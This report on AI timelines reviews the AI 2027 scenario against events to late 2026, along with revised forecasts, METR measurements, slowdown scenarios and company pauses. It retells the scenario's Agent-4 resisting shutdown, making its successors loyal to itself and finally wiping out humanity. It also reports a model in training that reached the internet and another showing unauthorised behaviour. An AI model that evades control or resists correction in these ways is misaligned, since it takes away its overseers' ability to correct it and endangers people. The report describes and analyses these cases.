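Agent-4 has goals that its developers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and only occasionally rewarded honesty, and outside a few checkable subjects it could not distinguish honest answers from those that merely looked honest. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had given this kind of goal perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance, because an AI's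 exact goals are very hard to predict.

The two endings diverge when an oversight committee must decide what to do with Agent-4. At that point the public is alarmed and a Chinese rival is close behind.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which helps build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The new systems gain more and more control. At the start of the next decade, AI wipes out humanity to make room for its infrastructure, according to the summary in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Alexander explained the date at launch by saying that a hostile AI would have to wait until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

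In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in outside experts, who discover that Agent-4 has been trying to make the next generation loyal to itself. The company shuts it down and replaces it with more transparent models, Safer-1 and Safer-2. Humanity survives, but a few dozen technology executives and American officials end up with most of the power. Rodriguez and Cox call this an irreversible concentration of power. The authors didn't hope for this outcome either, and have since described the future they would prefer in another scenario, *AI 2040*.

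The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the story as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reported. Alexander suggested reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile, meaning that he expected only about a one in five chance of AI progressing at least that fast.

### How events have compared with the story

In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace the two had predicted. In July they revised this to about 75 per cent, based on a preliminary analysis.

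A pace of 1 means that a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, which is a pace of about 0.2.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated such a pace for each measure, grouped similar predictions and averaged the groups. This gave between 58 and 66 per cent, depending on the type of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They preferred the lower figures, but the choice of method made as much difference as the five months of news between February and July.

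In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months (32 divided by 0.65), until May 2029. The authors expected it to take about a year longer than that, because they thought the growth of training compute and staff would slow.

Some measures did much better than the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

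The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure most important to the plot. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the speedup was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65 per cent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that the revenue of AI companies had since overtaken the prediction, which is good evidence that the models are useful. But few of the people who pay for AI are doing AI research.

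The scenario's political predictions have held up less well. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, concentrating its best researchers and most of its new chips in one project. When the AI Futures Project reviewed this in August 2026, it saw no sign of anything like it. Forecasters have no trend to extend for the Chinese leadership's decisions, as they do for benchmark scores.

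### Why the dates moved back and then forward

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the authors' earlier forecasting model in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. This was largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder became late 2029, and Lifland's became early 2032.

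In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR had revised its set of tasks, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Both men concluded that the time horizon was doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had previously assumed.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this judgement brought his date forward by about six months.

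Nobody really knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so in August 2026 the group switched mainly to another method, based on how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simplest version is:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the speed-up today, u(t) the speed-up after t months, and d the doubling time in months. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI is no help. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. So u(t) − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. His overall forecast moved only slightly.

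The forecast depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If it was already 4, as Anthropic's employees had reported, the same formula gives September 2027. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound, the formula gives spring 2030. An error in measuring today's speed-up can shift the forecast by two and a half years, even if everything else in the formula is right.

### The November forecast and its methods

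Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates much further forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

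This was a big change. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

The new forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher more loosely than *AI 2027* did. The AI now has to be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *AI 2027* also required it to be much faster than people and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A forecast of 2027 under the new definition therefore doesn't quite mean that the original scenario is back on schedule.

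From METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, about 80 per cent of it due to AI, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7, which they considered five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
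| Extrapolating reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple growth model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, without accelerating further, until it reaches the level a superhuman AI researcher would need. The later date allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

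*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence about taste. Twenty models designed experiments and interpreted the results for eight open-ended research problems, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for every model. A model that reached an expert's score with half the experimental computing power counted as having twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 relative to the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

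The forecasters think that the best researchers have about four times the taste of a typical one. If AI matched a typical researcher in September 2026, it would need two more doublings to equal the best. As a rough calculation, that would take six months at the recent rate, until March 2027, or 28 months at the earlier rate, until January 2029. The faster trend is less than a year old, and it disappears when Sherburn looks at the models' final scores instead of their use of computing power. *TasteVal* also sets the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test the choice of what to study, which may be the hardest part.

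For **labour uplift**, the forecasters extrapolated the growth in the speed-up that Anthropic's researchers report from using AI. They suspect that this method is too cautious because it ignores the effect of further automation, but also that the researchers overestimate their speed-up.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried a more objective approach. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Newer models therefore do help more, at least on one well-defined task. Because the study compared two AI models, it can't confirm how much faster people work with AI than without it.

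Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research and development AI does, with tasks sorted by degree of automation. The forecasters extended the trends in that graph. A trend in the share of tasks can mislead if the last few are much harder to automate than the rest. This is plausible in AI research, where deciding what is worth doing would be among the last tasks automated.

Each extra point on the capabilities index seems to be raising AI's usefulness for research by a larger factor than the one before. If that continues, the forecast date for AI overtaking human AI researchers is December 2027, using the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps their research. The date moves up to July 2027 if the forecasters instead assume that AI did little useful research a year earlier and that all the acceleration came after that.

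In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating AI progress. Nobody knows whether it can, so the model's date adds little to the case for 2027.

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, varying uncertain quantities such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters kept only simulations with an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical remaining simulation, AI's taste had already matched a median researcher's by September, and further automation then sped up progress, so the predicted date is very early. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both conditions than in most that met only the first.

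### Why the model gave the speed-up less than 4 per cent

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. His August estimates help to explain this. A coding speed-up of 2 that doubles every five months, as the formula describes, reaches only about 2.5 by November, which is far too little to double overall progress. According to Redwood Research, that would require researchers to work about five times as fast, or about eight times as fast in the AI Futures Project's own model.

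METR's finding contradicts the assumption behind the move to later dates in December 2025, which was that AI would do little to speed up research until it could do all the coding. Lifland and colleagues changed both the model's inputs and its structure to try to find where the model was wrong, but reached no strong conclusions.

This makes the February 2027 date hard to trust. Filtering works well if the model is basically right and only some of its inputs were wrong. But if the model left out something important, the surviving simulations match METR's figure by accident, which gives no reason to trust their later predictions. The forecasters seem to have recognized this problem, since their own forecast is for some time in 2027, not February specifically.

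### The case for caution

Five of the six dates in the table fall in 2027, but the methods behind them rely on overlapping evidence. The filtered model depends directly on METR's estimate, and the taste and index methods also start from the recent acceleration. The labour and automation methods use Anthropic's own reports. Most of this evidence comes from one company, and much of it is redacted. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

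A small error in the shared source would matter a lot. If the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the gain, the share the forecasters used for May, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. Most of the surprise that led the forecasters to change their dates would disappear.

Evidence from OpenAI is less dramatic. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. A similar question defines an Automated Coder, but the answer would have to be every human software engineer. The median is well below that threshold, although the true value could be higher because people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues in a survey. The agents' success also varied a lot by type of work, from 79 per cent at monitoring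 training runs to 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam similarly found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's chart would predict.

The revisions are another reason for caution. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their forecasts, recording their mistakes and revising in both directions. But AI's contribution to research went from 17 per cent of the predicted level in February to five months ahead of schedule in November. Either it rose extraordinarily fast, or the forecasters still can't measure it well. They moved their forecast forward by up to three years because of one report, and the next could lead them to move it back just as far.

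Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier, but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks METR's report should have changed fewer minds than it did, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

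His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is fairly small, since both consider 2027 a realistic date. His lower figure seems easier to defend because the methods depend so much on one company's unpublished evidence and on a trend in research taste that is less than a year old. He concludes that, whatever the exact figure, a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time or if it falls apart when 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher.

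## Scenarios in which progress slows or takes longer to matter

People doubt that an intelligence explosion will come in 2027 for different reasons. Some expect AI models to stop getting much better. Others expect them to keep improving at roughly the recent rate. Still others accept that models may improve very fast, but think companies, governments and armies will need decades to make full use of them.

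People often confuse these claims, but evidence against one can have no bearing on the others. A model that broke every record would be strong evidence against a plateau, yet hospitals could still take ten years to adopt it.

| Claim | Why it might be true | What to expect from 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities stop improving | Good training data runs out, bigger models bring little gain, and investors stop paying for them | New models are cheaper and more reliable but barely more capable, and many AI companies fail |
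| Capabilities improve steadily | AI makes researchers faster, but scarce chips and harder problems use up the gain | The capabilities index keeps rising by about 15 points a year, and people still choose what to research |
| Capabilities improve fast but spread slowly | Organisations have to redesign their work, check that AI is reliable and satisfy regulators | Software and mathematics change a lot, while hospitals, factories and armed forces change much less |

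In August 2026, appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* estimated a 5 per cent chance that AI progress would plateau over the next 36 months, a 50 per cent chance that it would continue at its recent pace, and a 45 per cent chance that it would accelerate. The German institute deliberately left adoption out of its definitions, so slow adoption could occur in any of the three scenarios. The figures are one group's judgement, published three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

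### The plateau

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ in how fast AI progresses and in whether a single dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. In the plateau scenario, progress is slow and development is spread widely. The other scenarios include domination by a few American companies, geopolitical competition and a takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

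The plateau begins when companies have used up the high-quality text on the internet and cannot make good enough substitutes. They rely instead on trial and error: a model attempts a task, and a program called a verifier grades the result. This works for code and mathematics, but every new subject needs its own verifier, and the models learn to get high grades without mastering the tasks. Investors lose patience. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on a training run with five times more compute than any public model.

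In the first ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups fold, but people go on using the AI they already have, and by 2029 it is an ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds but does not lead to an intelligence explosion. Four months later, another company releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. By December 2027, outsiders have removed the model's safeguards. Hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and relations between the major powers get worse as governments ignore attacks on their rivals.

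The scenario dates from July 2025, so its predictions for 2026 can be compared with events. It correctly predicted that coding agents would be routine by the middle of the year. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It also correctly predicted that AI would have more trouble on tasks where no program can check the answer, although models are improving at these too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

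OpenAI may have hit something like a data wall. In November 2026 the company published the perplexity of its models before any later training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. Perplexity started improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have produced this pattern. If the pattern is real, progress continued for almost three years while one of its main sources had stalled.

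The scenario's two most important predictions for 2026, that investment would dry up and that capabilities would level off by the end of the year, were wrong. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. METR found that the length of task the best models could finish was still doubling about every 3.6 months. A plateau could still begin in 2027 or 2028, but it would need a cause that had not yet slowed progress by late 2026.

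### Steady progress without an explosion

In the steady scenario, AI helps with research, but the feedback loop never leads to runaway progress. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. iXBT reported that, by OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, the company's frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimated for the whole field since late 2024, whereas METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at 90 per cent.

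Anthropic may therefore be a special case. Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that training compute was not the cause, since a company can also increase its spending on other things.

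People also still came up with most of the important ideas at OpenAI. Its researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the first stage of training developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had found key insights. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had needed a person to intervene at least once.

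OpenAI's plans have also become vaguer. In 2025 it aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 it expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research alongside people by March 2028, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reported. In September it again wrote of building an automated AI researcher by the same date, but one that works under human supervision.

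Progress would still be fast if the exponential trend continued without accelerating. If the best models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach ten-week tasks in late 2027 and two-year tasks in late 2028. AI capabilities in 2029 would then be very different from those in 2026, at least on the kind of tasks that METR uses.

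The trend could slow if companies can no longer increase their computing power as quickly. In a talk hosted by AI Engineer (2025), a conference series, METR's Joel Becker asked what would happen if compute growth slowed around 2028. He assumed that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve the pace of that rise. On the figures above, AI would first complete tasks of a full working year in about July 2028. If the pace halved in January 2028, that would slip to about March 2029. The eight-month delay would be useful but would not make AI safe.

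### Fast progress that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for slow adoption. They argue that AI is an important but "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. By "normal," they mean that people will adapt to AI and keep control of it, as they have with other powerful technologies, and that its effects will unfold over decades.

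*AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps that forecasts tend to merge. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products, and only later do organisations restructure to take full advantage of them. In slides included in that work, Narayanan stresses that a big gap separates models from products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

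Electricity is the classic case. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the whole factory around small motors at each machine. The essay also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when a hospital used it. Failures like this give doctors a good reason to adopt such tools slowly, and even a better model would still need to be tested on real patients.

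The theory predicts impressive AI but fairly ordinary economic statistics for 2027 to 2029. It predicts a similar delay in armed forces, which have to test a system, connect it to classified networks and old equipment, and train people to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made clear that a stall in AI capabilities would not prove them right. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and warned that anyone who came round to their view because of one product might not have understood it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor said in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the attempt to measure them.

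There is some evidence that better models do not spread through companies on their own. OpenAI created a subsidiary, DeployCo, to send engineers into companies and install AI there. The Decoder took this as a tacit admission that putting AI to work is much harder than offering a chatbot.

AI companies, however, adopt new models very quickly. At the prices outside customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. Between May and October, the agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold. These researchers know the technology well, need no regulator's approval for most of what they do, and can discard bad results. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals and factories while AI research speeds up.

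Slow adoption also helps global stability less than one might hope. If an army needs ten years to turn a better model into better weapons, that should reassure its rivals. But criminals and intelligence agencies can use a new hacking tool the day they get it, while a water company may take years to replace its old software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use the same AI to find the flaws first, which is true of large software companies but much less true of a water company.

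### How long a task AI can do in real work

Naam's critique supports both steady progress and slow adoption. He puts task lengths at 80 per cent success at 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Both are far below benchmark trends, even though he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The original curve in *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. Faisal reports that, by Naam's estimate, the gap had roughly tripled since June.

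METR had already accepted much of this. METR (2026) wrote in January that most jobs that take months require people to work together, while its tasks do not. It also warned that the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how sharply the growth of time horizons accelerates, and that there is little data on this. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin listed other differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged. A program can score every METR task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam credits the forecasters for saying that real work might be much harder than METR's tests.

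So the main dispute is about growth, and the choice of an 80 per cent success rate matters a lot to it. OpenAI published success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October. The table shows the results of drawing a curve like METR's through those points, using the middle of each range as the task length.

| Success rate | Task length in March 2026 | Task length in October 2026 | Doubling time |
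|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | A year and a half |

This calculation is rough, especially for 80 per cent, because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the data. But it suggests that Naam is right about reliability, because agents hardly improved at dependably finishing short tasks. The forecasters also seem not far wrong about reach, because agents became much better at sometimes finishing long ones.

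A 50 per cent success rate is very useful to an AI researcher, who can run ten attempts and keep one that works, but an accountant or air traffic controller needs far more than 80 per cent. If the pattern continues, AI research could accelerate for some time before AI is reliable enough for much of the economy.

The company data could be misleading because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent.

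### What the Remote Labor Index adds

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against the view that AI makes rapid progress only on tidy tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. People then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professionals more than about 11 hours.

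The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models barely help with real work. Most of these projects have no answer that a program can check, and some require several types of file and some taste. Fable 5.2 did slightly better on them than OpenAI's agents did on four- to eight-hour research tasks, even though the freelance projects were typically longer.

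But a success rate of 41.3 per cent still means failing almost six projects in ten, and a client who doesn't know which ones failed has to check them all. The projects also come with a clear brief and all the necessary files, and they leave out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, which makes up most of an employee's job. The index therefore can't show that AI could do 41 per cent of remote jobs, and it doesn't measure whether anyone is hiring AI. It is good evidence against a plateau but little evidence of how quickly AI will spread.

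### What surveyed experts expect

Experts in large surveys expect advanced AI much later than the specialist forecasting groups do. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but that can hardly explain a difference of about twenty years.

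The survey has problems, though. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of automating every task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, so many respondents can't have had a settled view. They also answered in autumn 2023, before reasoning models and useful coding agents existed. Their 50 per cent date for automating every task was already 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

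A newer panel's forecasts are closer to the specialists' but still more cautious. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and AI company staff, which of three descriptions would best fit the world in 2030. On average they gave rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks, about a 23 per cent chance. They gave slow progress a 28 per cent chance.

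People who follow AI full time have often been too cautious as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for a new model, though with a very large margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too low. By November the best models had reached about a working week. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted too much progress for 2025.

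The specialists know the recent evidence far better, but many chose this work because they expected AI to become dangerous soon. The surveys are a good reason to take a date in the 2030s or later seriously, but most respondents had seen none of the evidence from 2026, so the results are a weak basis for dismissing 2027.

### Why a stall would have dangers of its own

AI companies have promised to spend money that they will have only if AI keeps getting more useful. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter.

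If revenue kept growing at that rate, the company would take in $895 billion within about two years, but few businesses depend so heavily on continued growth. If revenue stopped growing, it would need 13 years to take in the same amount, and it would have to pay its staff and other bills from that money.

The effects of a stall would spread to the companies on the other side of these contracts. Chip makers, data centre owners and power companies have built for demand that would no longer come, and their lenders and shareholders would share the losses. The stock market might react long before revenue fell. In April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* suggested that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's time-horizon chart was holding up the global stock market. If so, a few disappointing models could do a lot of damage, even if the models already in use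 remained profitable.

There are also good reasons to expect something milder. Customers would still want the AI they have, and a company that stopped training ever larger models would save a lot of money. Suppliers might renegotiate contracts rather than bankrupt their biggest customer. The crash of internet shares in 2000 wiped out trillions of dollars but led to only a mild recession, while the crisis of 2008 was far worse because banks had borrowed heavily against bad mortgages. The damage from an AI slowdown would depend largely on how much of the boom is financed by debt and who holds that debt.

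Even a severe crash would not by itself count as a loss of global stability, if that is defined narrowly as war, nuclear use or collapse. It might calm relations between the great powers. In the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, talk of an arms race fades once governments stop believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge.

The commitments may be more dangerous before a stall than after one. A company that has to multiply its revenue to pay its bills has a strong reason to release the next model quickly, play down bad test results and resist any rule that would delay the release. Its suppliers and shareholders have the same interest. This makes a deliberate slowdown expensive for the companies that would have to carry it out.

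## Scenarios in which companies or governments slow development

In 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training more than once and Anthropic postponed training its next model, despite the cost. Neither company intended to stop altogether. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the leading companies had all settled on the mild word "pacing". Some members of Congress instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

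### Four kinds of slowdown

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve, without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He uses the term to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. One company can pace itself, but its rivals may not follow. Pacing a whole industry requires an agreement among competitors, and Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

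A temporary pause stops some or all training for a fixed time, or until engineers finish a particular job. A company can do this alone and at short notice. A national pause would need a government order or the consent of every leading company, and a worldwide one would need at least the United States and China to take part.

Under a conditional halt, development stops only if a model crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are good enough. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. Somebody has to choose the threshold, run the tests and be able to stop a company that wants to continue. If the company does all three itself, the halt depends on the company's own reliability.

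A ban permanently forbids a type of AI. It requires a law, an agency to enforce it and, eventually, similar laws in every country that could build that type of AI.

### What companies did in 2026

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter.

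Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had already slowed down. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a model in training found a way onto the internet. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models. It used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, fixed what they found and resumed on October 1, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company has since built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

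OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would mean halting its own runs if it had not done so.

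These pauses show that a leading company can stop and restart within weeks. They are weak evidence that it would stop for a year, because OpenAI paused each time to make a specific repair and could expect to resume competing soon.

Anthropic announced its own measures on November 30. It had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January 2027 at the earliest. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continues, that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. The company is also trying out a rule that nobody may use a model that advances the frontier to research more capable successors until 14 days after its training ends. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, according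 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### What governments did, and what remains a proposal

Amodei announced the measures alongside an outline for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted Congress to make frontier companies do five things:

1. Assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
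2. Submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Give independent evaluators much the same access as employees.
4. Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
5. Stop training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

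Diario TI noted that he proposed no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

OpenAI published a rival proposal the same day. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the company wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

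OpenAI proposes measuring capability by perplexity together with other tests, but relying heavily on perplexity would be a mistake. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on it would have missed nearly all the progress in that period. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity overlooks gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. The other tests would therefore have to detect most gains in capability.

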